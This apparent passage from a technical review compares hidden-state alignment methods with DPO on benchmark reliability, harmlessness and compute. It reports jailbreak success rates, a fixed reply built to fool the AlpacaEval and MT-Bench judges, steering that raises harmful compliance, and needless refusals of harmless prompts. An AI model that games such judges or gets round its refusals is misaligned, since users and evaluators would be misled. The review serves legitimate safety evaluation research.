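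Some evidence suggests that RAHF has this advantage. When Wedgwood and colleagues reran it at its original steering strength, it improved AlpacaEval scores on all three models, while their DPO recipe improved scores on only one.

But hidden-state methods also need tuning. RAHF's performance depends heavily on its steering strength and choice of layers, and PaLRS uses a search over four settings, though each trial takes little compute.

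To test whether one method needs less tuning than another, researchers need to fix the default settings of both in advance, run both unchanged on several new models and datasets, and compare their average and worst results. Nobody has done this for hidden-state methods and DPO on any scale.

### A fair tuning budget

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning runs, over ranges wide enough that the best setting isn't at the edge. Researchers choose each method's best setting using the same measure on validation prompts. They then retrain with that setting using a few random seeds and test the resulting models on new prompts. If one method needs much less compute per run, a second comparison at equal total compute would show how much it gains from the extra runs.

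It would be reasonable to try nine settings each for RAHF and DPO. The RAHF settings would combine three steering strengths with three sets of layers, and Liu and colleagues have already published results for five of these combinations. The DPO settings would combine three learning rates with three values of $\beta$, one of which should be 0.01.

Developers could compare nine DPO settings with the compute of about four full runs instead of nine, by training them all about 30% of the way and finishing only the best two. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the rankings at that point correlated with the final ones at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. Yu and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ stayed about the same as the dataset grew, so developers can choose it on 10,000 pairs, though 1,000 were too few to tell the values apart.

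## Can AlpacaEval and MT-Bench tell the methods apart?

Even with a well-tuned DPO baseline, researchers need a test that can detect a difference between DPO and a rival method. The RAHF and DSPA papers rely mainly on AlpacaEval, which has 805 short instructions, and MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions. In both, a language model judges the answers.

Both benchmarks can detect large gaps, like RAHF's lead over its failed PPO run. They usually can't separate a hidden-state method from a reasonable DPO run, because the gaps are close to the sampling error and smaller than some of the judges' known biases. So small leads over DPO are unconvincing, and ties are poor evidence that two methods are equally good.

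### How large a gap chance can produce

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On LLaMA2-7B, Liu and colleagues report 87.44% for RAHF-SCIT and 83.68% for DPO, so the standard errors are about 1.2 and 1.3 points. If the scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their 3.8-point gap would be $\sqrt{1.17^2+1.30^2}$, or 1.75 points, which makes the gap about 2.1 standard errors. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, or about 6% after doubling to account for RAHF's two variants.

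MT-Bench has 80 questions, a tenth as many as AlpacaEval. Suppose the difference between two models' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 2 points out of ten. The standard error of the average difference is then $2/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.22. RAHF-Dual led DPO by 0.06, and the 95% interval around that lead runs from about −0.4 to 0.5. Under the same assumption, a true difference must be at least 0.6 for MT-Bench to detect it four times out of five.

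The table shows these calculations for RAHF's original results and for DSPA's results with all the preference pairs. A positive gap means the hidden-state method scored higher than DPO.

| Method and model | AlpacaEval gap | In standard errors | MT-Bench gap | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT, LLaMA2-7B | +3.8 | +2.1 | −0.17 | −0.8 |
| RAHF-Dual, LLaMA2-7B | +3.3 | +1.9 | +0.06 | +0.3 |
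| RAHF-Dual, Mistral-7B | +2.6 | +2.0 | +0.88 | +3.9 |
| DSPA, Gemma-2-2B | +3.5 | +1.8 | +0.03 | +0.1 |
| DSPA, Gemma-2-9B | +2.6 | +1.3 | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| DSPA, Qwen3-8B | −6.8 | −3.3 | −0.66 | −3.0 |

DSPA's loss on Qwen3-8B is the only difference that is clear on both benchmarks. MT-Bench also separates RAHF-Dual from DPO on Mistral, but that DPO run had barely improved on SFT.

These figures slightly understate how well AlpacaEval can separate the methods, because both methods answer the same prompts and tend to do well on the same ones. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which one method beats the reference model and the other loses to it. The standard error of a gap $\Delta$ between their win rates is then $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$. If the verdicts on RAHF-SCIT and DPO were independent, their win rates imply that the verdicts would differ on about 25% of prompts. If they actually differed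 on only 15%, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and RAHF-SCIT's lead would be 2.8 standard errors. Liu and colleagues report only the overall win rates, so readers can't calculate $d$.

Variation between training runs, by contrast, makes the lead less certain. If retraining with a new random seed moves each method's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the unpaired standard error rises from 1.75 to 2.25 points, and the lead is then only 1.7 standard errors. Adding more prompts would not reduce the error that comes from retraining.

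### How many prompts it takes to show a match

Suppose a hidden-state method and DPO are equally good, and each wins about half its comparisons with a reference model. A researcher wants an 80% chance of ruling out that the hidden-state method is 2 points worse.

1. Each win rate has a variance of $0.25/n$, so the gap between two independent win rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$.
2. The bottom of the 95% interval, which is the measured gap minus 1.96 standard errors, must be above −2 points.
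3. The true gap is zero, so the measured gap is above −0.84 standard errors in 80% of experiments.
4. The researcher therefore needs $0.84+1.96=2.80$ standard errors to fit within 2 points.
5. Setting $\sqrt{0.5/n}=0.02/2.80$ gives $n=0.5\times140^2=9{,}800$ prompts for each method.

If the results are paired by prompt, the 0.5 in the last step becomes $d$. If the judge instead compares the two methods' answers directly, the 0.5 becomes 0.25, because there is only one win rate to estimate. The margin is then how far that win rate may fall below 50%.

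| Margin (points) | Unpaired | Paired, verdicts differ on 30% of prompts | Head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,570 | 940 | 780 |
| 3 | 4,360 | 2,610 | 2,180 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 5,880 | 4,900 |

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and unpaired scores near 50%, the smallest margin that gives a test of whether two methods match an 80% chance of success is about 7 points. Few people would say a method matches another if it might be 7 points worse.

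Yin and colleagues' comparison of FPO with DPO shows the advantage of judging methods head to head. On AlpacaEval, the interval for FPO's win rate against DPO stayed above 47% on both models, so FPO matches DPO if we allow a 3-point margin. However, preference training had barely changed the 9B models.

### Longer answers and better style

Judges have tended to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself under different instructions. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise cut the rate to 22.9%. The 14-point gain from one line in the prompt is almost four times RAHF-SCIT's lead over DPO.

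Their correction predicts each verdict with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\left((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The first term compares the quality of model $m$ and reference $b$. The second depends on the difference in answer length, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The third accounts for instructions that suit one model better. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, suppose two models are equally good and $\phi$ is 0.5. If one model's answers are one standard deviation longer, that model wins 59% of the time before the correction and 50% after.

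The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO had led a version of GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8%, with answers more than twice as long. After the correction, the two were almost level, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

Answer length could favour either side in a comparison with DPO. The models that fell furthest in the rankings after the length correction were open models trained with RLHF, so preference training may win some comparisons by making answers longer. RAHF amplifies whatever separates its two training conditions, which could include length. DSPA suppresses filler phrases, which might shorten its answers and make it win less often. Liu and colleagues used the uncorrected AlpacaEval and don't report answer lengths, so we don't know how much length contributed to RAHF's lead.

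Newer judges may have less of this bias toward length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between extra length and the judge's verdict. That is encouraging for future comparisons, but RAHF's scores came from an older GPT-4.

MT-Bench scores also depend heavily on style. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, which raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on 77 times as much text gave 6.00, yet the two fine-tuned models differed by 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. DSPA's edits mostly concern discourse and style, so its near-ties with DPO on MT-Bench could hide a difference in what the two methods taught besides style.

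### Answer order and self-preference

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues generated two answers to each question with the same model and asked GPT-4 to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time and favoured the first answer in 30% of cases. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that some had almost no position bias, while the worst favoured one position about 69% of the time.

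MT-Bench avoids position bias by scoring one answer at a time, and AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers. Randomising stops the bias from favouring either model, but any verdict that depends on position is then decided by chance. These chance verdicts pull win rates toward 50%, which makes the methods look more alike than they are.

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, though they had too little data to call this a bias. *UDA* (2025) later reported differences from −38% to +90% between judges' ratings of their own answers and other judges' ratings. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a confound in such measurements and estimates that removing it could cut measurement error by 89.6%.

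For RAHF and DPO, the bigger worry is that GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and then judged models trained on those ratings. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour student models related to them. Most of this advantage should cancel out between RAHF and DPO because both were trained on the same ratings. It would not cancel out if one method reproduced GPT-4's preferences more strongly, which might happen with RAHF because of its amplification.

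A model can score highly on both benchmarks without answering the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, designed a fixed reply to confuse the judge and submitted it for every prompt. It scored 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 57.5% and 8.96 for the best verified models at the time. Simple persuasive replies won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce a reply that confuses the judge this way.

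### Scores near the ceiling and the floor

The original AlpacaEval compares models against text-davinci-003, which is now so weak that even small models nearly always beat it. On Mistral-7B, RAHF-Dual and DPO both beat it in more than 90% of comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small difference in quality changes the win rate $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, while the standard error is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The number of prompts needed to detect the difference is therefore proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$. Detecting the same difference in quality takes about twice as many prompts at a win rate around 85% as at one around 50%, and nearly four times as many at one around 93%.

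With a stronger reference model, small models can go from winning nearly all their comparisons to losing nearly all of them. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its reference, and the Gemma 2 2B model that FSRL started from won only 8% of its comparisons, which is as uninformative as winning 92%.

DPO on LLaMA2-7B averaged 5.7 on MT-Bench, but its first-turn scores were near the top of the scale for writing (9.6) and STEM (9.1) and near the bottom for coding (1.6). If two models both answer the writing questions almost perfectly and fail most of the coding ones, those questions contribute little to the comparison.

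### Why agreement with people doesn't settle a close comparison

One argument for model judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, and experts agreed with each other on 81%. Norman and colleagues object that 85% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But much of that drop seems to come from counting ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other (66% and 63%).

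Agreement on the ranking of models is higher still. Dubois and colleagues compared length-controlled AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 across 38 models. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.907 between its own judging system and human experts.

However, a high correlation across many models is compatible with getting every close comparison wrong. Rank 38 models from best to worst, then swap the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Every model moves one place, and the rank correlation with the original order is

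$$1-\frac{6\times38}{38\,(38^2-1)}\approx0.996.$$

A judge that produced this ranking would put 19 neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and still score above 0.98. Two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with RAHF and the other with DPO, are much more like one of these neighbouring pairs than like two models picked at random from the leaderboard.

Judges also do worse on close pairs. GPT-4's agreement with people fell from nearly 100% for very unequal models to about 70% for closely matched ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that the performance of automatic rankings "declines sharply" when models are similar. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistent verdicts often come from the comparisons that matter least for recovering a ranking. This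 is a good defence of a leaderboard, but a study of whether RAHF beats DPO depends on the verdict for one such close pair.

Random judge errors shrink the measured difference between methods. Suppose people prefer method A to method B in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks the answer people prefer 70% of the time. The judge then gives A a win rate of $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4$, or 54%. Detecting this smaller lead takes about six times as many prompts as detecting the original one.

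More prompts do not correct a judge's systematic errors. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five recent judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models, each with a human vote. People had a clear preference in 23 of the pairs of models they examined. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with people on 22 of those pairs, and needed only 25 verdicts per pair. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off, showed a clear preference on 14 pairs even with up to 100 verdicts each, and agreed with people on only seven.

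Han and Kim's judges also strongly favored particular companies' models. This matters less when comparing two variants of one model, because the bias should affect both equally. Biases tied to how the methods' outputs differ, such as in length and formatting, would remain.

### What has replaced the two benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2, with its standard correction for response length, has largely replaced the original version. Researchers also use Arena-Hard and WildBench, a benchmark of prompts from real users.

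Researchers still use the older benchmarks. Wedgwood and colleagues used both to evaluate DSPA in March 2026, and Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as the most widely used benchmark for testing judges. But MT-Bench doesn't separate good judges from bad ones very well. The 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, a newer test whose questions have objectively correct answers.

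Scoring answers out of ten is also a poor way to compare strong models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), answers from GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o averaged 9.3 and 9.4 on a small set of questions. GPT-4 had already reached 8.99 on MT-Bench in 2023.

Newer benchmarks are harder but not necessarily more precise. Comparing RAHF and DPO on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, instead of AlpacaEval would raise the standard error of a win rate near 50% from 1.8 to 2.2 points.

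### A better test would be cheap

Having the judge compare the two methods' answers directly would be the most useful change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 87.44% and 83.68% against the same reference imply that RAHF-SCIT would beat DPO in about 58% of direct comparisons. In RAHF's human evaluation, it won 60%, counting each tie as half a win. On 805 prompts, a 58% win rate would be more than 4 standard errors above an even split, about twice as many as separate the two published win rates.

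Researchers should show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. They should also report answer lengths and a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. Length control assumes that extra length is not itself valuable, so the raw win rate is still useful when people want detail.

Using several judges would help expose a bad one. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstatter and colleagues, 2024) proposed panels of different models for this reason. But the judges may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges did no better than the best single judge.

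None of this judging costs much. Han and Kim's 60,000 verdicts cost about $157. At that price, judging 4,900 prompts head to head in both orders, enough to detect the 2-point margin, would cost about $26. Prompts are also plentiful, since the Chatbot Arena data they used contained 65,636 comparisons after filtering.

Repeating the training would take more compute. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, ruling out a 2-point deficit takes at least four runs of each method, even with unlimited prompts. Three runs of each would still be much better than one.

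Human raters are too expensive for thousands of comparisons, but they could help researchers choose a judge. Two or three people could each rate the same 200 pairs of answers from the methods being compared. Researchers would then use the judge that agreed with these raters most often to test the methods on new prompts. With 200 pairs, the standard error of a judge's agreement rate is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a judge as unreliable as GPT-6 Luna was in Han and Kim's study.

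## Do the methods match RLHF and DPO on harmlessness?

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench consist mostly of ordinary requests, so a model can score well on both and still help with dangerous ones. A developer who replaces RLHF or DPO with a hidden-state method also needs to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests and whether it has started to refuse harmless ones.

The evidence so far favours DPO. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that DPO cut the success rates of two jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 41% and 29% to under 3%. The best of the three steering methods they tested achieved only about 30% of that reduction. But they didn't test RAHF, RE-Control, PaLRS, CAST or DSPA. There is very little evidence about how those methods affect refusals, and even less evidence about PPO.

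### RAHF's Toxigen scores

Liu and colleagues ran one safety test on RAHF. They used Toxigen, a dataset of benign and implicitly harmful sentences, and measured how often each model classified them correctly.

| Method | Toxigen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT | 67.45 |
| DPO | 59.26 |
| RAHF-Dual | 50.85 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 49.89 |
| PPO | 48.62 |
| HIR | 43.09 |

SCIT scored 8 points above DPO, and the difference is probably not due to chance. The test almost certainly had 940 sentences, because all six scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 940. With that many sentences, 8 points is 3.7 standard errors. Dual, however, scored 8 points below DPO.

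Liu and colleagues conclude that RAHF did not harm the model's safety, but they don't report a score for the starting model, so the results can't show whether any method raised or lowered safety.

Several of the models may also have done no better than guessing. If half the sentences are harmful, random guessing would score about 50%, and Dual, SFT and PPO are all within one standard error of that. HIR's score is about four standard errors below 50%, which guessing would almost never produce. The two classes may be uneven, and HIR may have given nearly the same answer every time. If 43% of the sentences belonged to one class, a model that always chose the other would score 57%, almost as high as DPO.

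The bigger problem is that a model can correctly label a sentence as harmful and still write harmful sentences on request. SCIT's training may help with labelling in particular, because its two contrasting instructions mention harm and social bias.

RAHF's human raters gave a single verdict on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together, so the evaluation doesn't measure harmlessness separately. RE-Control's rewards on HH-RLHF also combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one number.

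### ProFS and toxic language

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) evaluated the text the models write. Their method, ProFS, is a borderline hidden-state method because it edits the model's weights but calculates the edit directly from hidden states, without training.

ProFS starts with pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. At each of the upper layers, it subtracts the hidden state for the non-toxic text from the one for the toxic text and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix $T$. It then removes the part of each row that points along the average non-toxic state, because that direction mostly represents punctuation and common words. A singular value decomposition finds the directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that account for most of what remains, and ProFS removes them from the weights:

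$$W_{\mathrm{edited}}=\left(I-\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_iv_i^{\top}\right)W.$$

A layer's feed-forward block adds to the hidden state through the matrix $W$, so after the edit the block can't add anything along the removed directions. In GPT-2, the top two directions corresponded mostly to swear words and insults.

To test the edit, Uppaal and colleagues gave models the beginnings of texts that tend to provoke toxic continuations and scored the results with a classifier. On a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, toxicity fell from 48.0 to 36.4 with DPO and to 26.8 with ProFS, even though DPO used 2,000 pairs and ProFS used 500. ProFS made the model slightly worse than DPO did at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity (lower is better) from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 for DPO. On four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, ProFS changed the average score on seven ability tests by less than 0.7 points.

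These are good results for a method that requires no training, but the DPO run used default settings from an earlier study, while Uppaal and colleagues chose the number of directions for ProFS by cross-validation.

A low toxicity score can also come from a broken model. Leaving the common-word direction in $T$ reduced toxicity to 9.9, but it raised perplexity to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

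### Why wrong labels barely affect ProFS

ProFS handles mislabelled pairs much better than DPO. When Uppaal and colleagues flipped up to half the labels, ProFS gave almost the same results, while DPO got worse. Swapping a pair's labels turns its row $t$ into $-t$, but this doesn't change the directions ProFS finds, because they depend only on the sum of the products $tt^{\top}$, and $(-t)(-t)^{\top}=tt^{\top}$.

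This is an advantage because people often disagree about what is toxic, but it also means that ProFS hardly uses the labels. If someone flipped all of them, DPO would train the model to be more toxic, while ProFS would remove almost the same directions. ProFS therefore suits problems where the main difference between the two sets of texts is something developers want to remove, such as swearing. It is less obviously suited to teaching a model when to refuse, because refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others.

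Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS on broader preferences, using a version of HH-RLHF with chosen responses from GPT-4. With 500 pairs, ProFS beat the original Mistral-7B in 78.2% of comparisons, compared with 74.1% for DPO. This is encouraging, but 500 pairs is very little data for DPO, and a single win rate doesn't separate harmlessness from helpfulness.

Measuring toxicity in short continuations leaves most of harmlessness untested. For example, polite instructions for a crime would score low on toxicity. ProFS may also miss some toxicity because it finds directions one layer at a time, and *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) argues that such directions fail to capture all the toxic features.

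### Steering and DPO on the same safety data

Guan and colleagues tested refusals directly. They applied DPO and three steering methods to chat models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using the same 5,406 preference pairs for each method. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes a vector from the safe and unsafe responses, much as PaLRS does. Probe-based steering trains a linear classifier to tell safe states from unsafe ones and adds the direction it finds. Flow trains a small network that moves an unsafe state toward a safe one in three steps, so its edit depends on the current state.

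The table shows averages over the three models. The two columns named after jailbreaks give the percentage of harmful requests that the model helped with. Needless refusals are refusals of XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't.

| Method | AIM jailbreak | Refusal suppression jailbreak | Needless refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 41.1 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 65.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 65.3 |
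| CAA | 40.7 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 66.3 |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 | 28.9 | 20.3 | 65.7 |
| Flow | 30.8 | 19.8 | 28.1 | 61.6 |

DPO's lead is far too large to be explained by judging errors, since the judge, a DeepSeek model, agreed with a human reviewer on 98.6% of 624 responses. DPO refused more harmless requests, but nearly all of that increase came from the smallest model. On Llama 3.1 8B, neither jailbreak ever worked after DPO, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. Flow refused harmless requests about as often as DPO on average and lost 4 points on MMLU.

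The steering methods might have done better at higher strengths. CAA and probe-based steering barely changed any score, which suggests their edits were too small. In a later sweep, doubling Flow's strength on the largest model cut harmful compliance from 26% to 17% without increasing needless refusals. But no method in the published sweep got below 17% on any model. Steering also had some advantage in the main comparison, because Guan and colleagues chose its layers using 64 prompts from the benchmark and one of the two jailbreaks. They ran one DPO configuration.

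Flow did beat DPO when data were scarce. The next table shows how often the refusal suppression jailbreak succeeded on the smallest model. Before alignment, it succeeded 34.9% of the time.

| Preference pairs | DPO | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| 500 | 28.8 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| 2,000 | 12.8 | 26.9 |
| 5,406 | 0.3 | 25.6 |

This result resembles DSPA's and has the same weakness. DPO processed 256 pairs per update and made two passes through the data, so with 200 pairs it updated its weights only about twice. Flow made ten passes in much smaller batches. Training DPO for longer on the 200 pairs would show whether Flow needs less data than DPO.

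### When steering weakens refusals

Steering meant to improve safety can also make a model less safe. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAA at a middle layer and the highest strength raised harmful compliance from 39% to 62% and cut needless refusals from 11.5% to 2%, apparently because the vector made the model more compliant in general. A vector meant to improve maths might have the same effect, so developers should test refusals after any steering.

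DSPA is a good candidate for such a test because it turns down an apparent safety feature on Gemma-2-9B. This could weaken refusals if they depend on that feature, but the feature might instead contribute to harmful text, in which case turning it down would make the model safer. Wedgwood and colleagues ran no safety benchmark, so nobody knows which effect occurs. For CAST, Zhang and colleagues say that their metrics are not a comprehensive safety assessment.

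### Training hidden states on moral judgements

In one large experiment, a hidden-state method beat DPO on harmful requests. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, ReSO, which trains a model's weights so that its hidden states group actions the way people do.

The training data are 251,334 crowd-sourced moral judgements. Suppose people's judgements place a killing closer to a severe injury than to a slap. ReSO then trains the hidden states to have the same ordering, by minimising

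$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta-0.05}{0.1}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the cosine similarity between the states for the killing and the injury minus the similarity between those for the killing and the slap. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.97, and if the first is higher by 0.25, it is 0.13. A KL penalty on ordinary text keeps the model's language close to the original.

Li and colleagues also ran DPO on the same judgements. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

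| Model | Starting model | DPO | ReSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 37.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0 | 21.3 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

ReSO's improvement over the starting models is impressive because its training data contain no refusals. It also raised scores on Flames, a Chinese-language harmlessness benchmark, on all four models, while DPO lowered them. However, some of the gain has less to do with morality, since training on scrambled judgements achieved between 20% and 48% of ReSO's reduction on the Qwen models. ReSO also made those models refuse more harmless requests.

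The comparison with DPO is much weaker. The DPO pairs consisted of moral judgements of an action, with the correct judgement as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. The models learned to answer moral questions from these pairs, but this is not how DPO is normally used to teach refusals. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the usual approach to safety training, in which the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful content. When Guan and colleagues used DPO with safe and unsafe responses, it nearly eliminated harmful compliance. Training both methods on the same data didn't reflect how either is normally used, and here it put DPO at a disadvantage.

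### DPO's harmlessness can be shallow too

DPO's low jailbreak rates can rise sharply after further fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless instructions, as a developer might do to adapt a model to a new task, and then repeated the AIM jailbreak. The jailbreak's average success rate on the DPO models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it rose from 6.7% to 86.9%.

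Steering wasn't a reliable solution. After fine-tuning, the average jailbreak success rate against Flow rose from 30.8% to 60.2%, so DPO was still ahead. On Llama, Flow's result depended on the layer. The success rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9% at layer 16 but rose from 7.7% to 71.2% at layer 8, where Flow had started out safer.

The test is slightly unfair to steering, because a developer could recompute the edit after fine-tuning, usually more easily than repeating DPO. Guan and colleagues didn't try recomputing the edit or repeating DPO, but they did find hidden states useful for detecting harmful answers. They trained a small classifier on another model's hidden states and replaced any answer it flagged with a refusal. This cut the average success rate on the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter DPO model from 50.0% to 4.2%, while needless refusals rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

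DPO can also fail to teach refusals at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts with a small Portuguese model, none of which worked. One run had nearly perfect training metrics, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The test was tiny, but this is the same kind of failure as FSRL's, where the preference loss was good and the model was bad. *RAS* (2026) cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training can concentrate refusals in the first few tokens of an answer. Such training may change how a model begins its answers more than what it will write.

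Researchers shouldn't rank a hidden-state method below DPO merely because someone can undo it. They should compare the two under the same attacks and the same later fine-tuning.

### What a broad harmlessness test would measure

A broad test would cover at least five things:

- Harmful compliance, both with and without jailbreaks. Direct requests alone leave little room for improvement, because Guan and colleagues' starting models complied with only 2.8% of them. Some attacks should also target the specific method. For models that reason before answering, researchers should score the reasoning too. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), one 7-billion-parameter model had unsafe reasoning 7.0% of the time but unsafe final answers only 1.1% of the time.
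- Needless refusal, since a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. DPO is no gold standard here. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports high rates of needless refusal on difficult harmless requests for every aligned model tested, including those trained with DPO.
- Conversations with several turns. An edit calculated from single answers might weaken or build up as the text gets longer.
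- Other languages, because preference pairs are often in English only.
- Retained ability, including maths, coding and general knowledge.

Researchers should compare methods at the same rate of needless refusal. For steering, they can adjust the steering strength until the steered model refuses harmless requests as often as the DPO model does, then see which model helps with fewer harmful requests.

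The DPO baseline should also use data suited to safety. In ordinary preference data, people sometimes prefer an unsafe response because it is more helpful. SafeDPO, a variant described in *BSO* (2026), swaps the preference labels when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe.

Testing too few prompts can also hide differences between methods. Neither jailbreak worked on the DPO-trained Llama model in about 313 attempts, but the true success rate of either could be as high as 1%. If a hidden-state method and DPO both comply with 1% of harmful requests, researchers need about 1,550 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the hidden-state method is less than 1 percentage point worse.

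## How much compute and how many parameters do the methods save?

A developer might accept a method slightly worse than DPO if it needed far fewer resources. Papers report the savings using five measures: trained parameters, training operations, peak memory, wall-clock time, and extra computation per generated token. A method can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

PaLRS and DSPA take little compute to set up once someone has found good settings and, for DSPA, trained the SAEs. The other methods save less than their descriptions suggest. RAHF needs about as much computation as the DPO run in its own paper, CAST trains very few parameters but requires a long search, and RE-Control adds computation to every generated token. Many of the biggest savings come from comparing with full fine-tuning, and DPO with LoRA already achieves most of those.

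### Why a tiny edit can be expensive to train

A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass. For a layer that computes $y=Wh$, the backward pass calculates two gradients of the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=W^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,h^{\top}.$$

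Backpropagation computes a gradient for the hidden state $h$, which carries the error back to earlier layers, and a gradient for the weights $W$, which determines the weight update. Each takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Freezing the model lets training skip the gradient for $W$, but training an edit at layer 16 of 32 still requires passing the error back through the 16 layers above it.

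The table gives the approximate operations per token for several kinds of training, in multiples of $P$. DPO adds a forward pass through the reference model.

| Method | Forward | Gradients for $h$ | Gradients for $W$ | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| DPO with LoRA | 2 | 2 | about 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Vector trained with DPO's loss, halfway up | 2 | 1 | about 0 | 2 | 5 |
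| Averaging hidden states | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Training a vector with 4,096 parameters takes five sixths as many operations per token as training a LoRA with 8 million parameters. Averaging methods save more compute because they have no backward pass.

### What a small parameter count saves

The number of trained parameters mainly affects memory. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser state. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 128 GB, not counting the activations stored for the backward pass. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB and 8 million trained parameters add about 0.13 GB.

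LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters from 8 billion to 8 million, which saves about 112 GB. Replacing the LoRA with one of CAST's controllers, which have 256 to 16,384 parameters, would save at most another 0.13 GB.

### Is RAHF computationally efficient?

Liu and colleagues call RAHF "computationally efficient" but don't report its running time or memory use. Their settings allow a rough comparison with their DPO run, which used LoRA and made three passes through the data.

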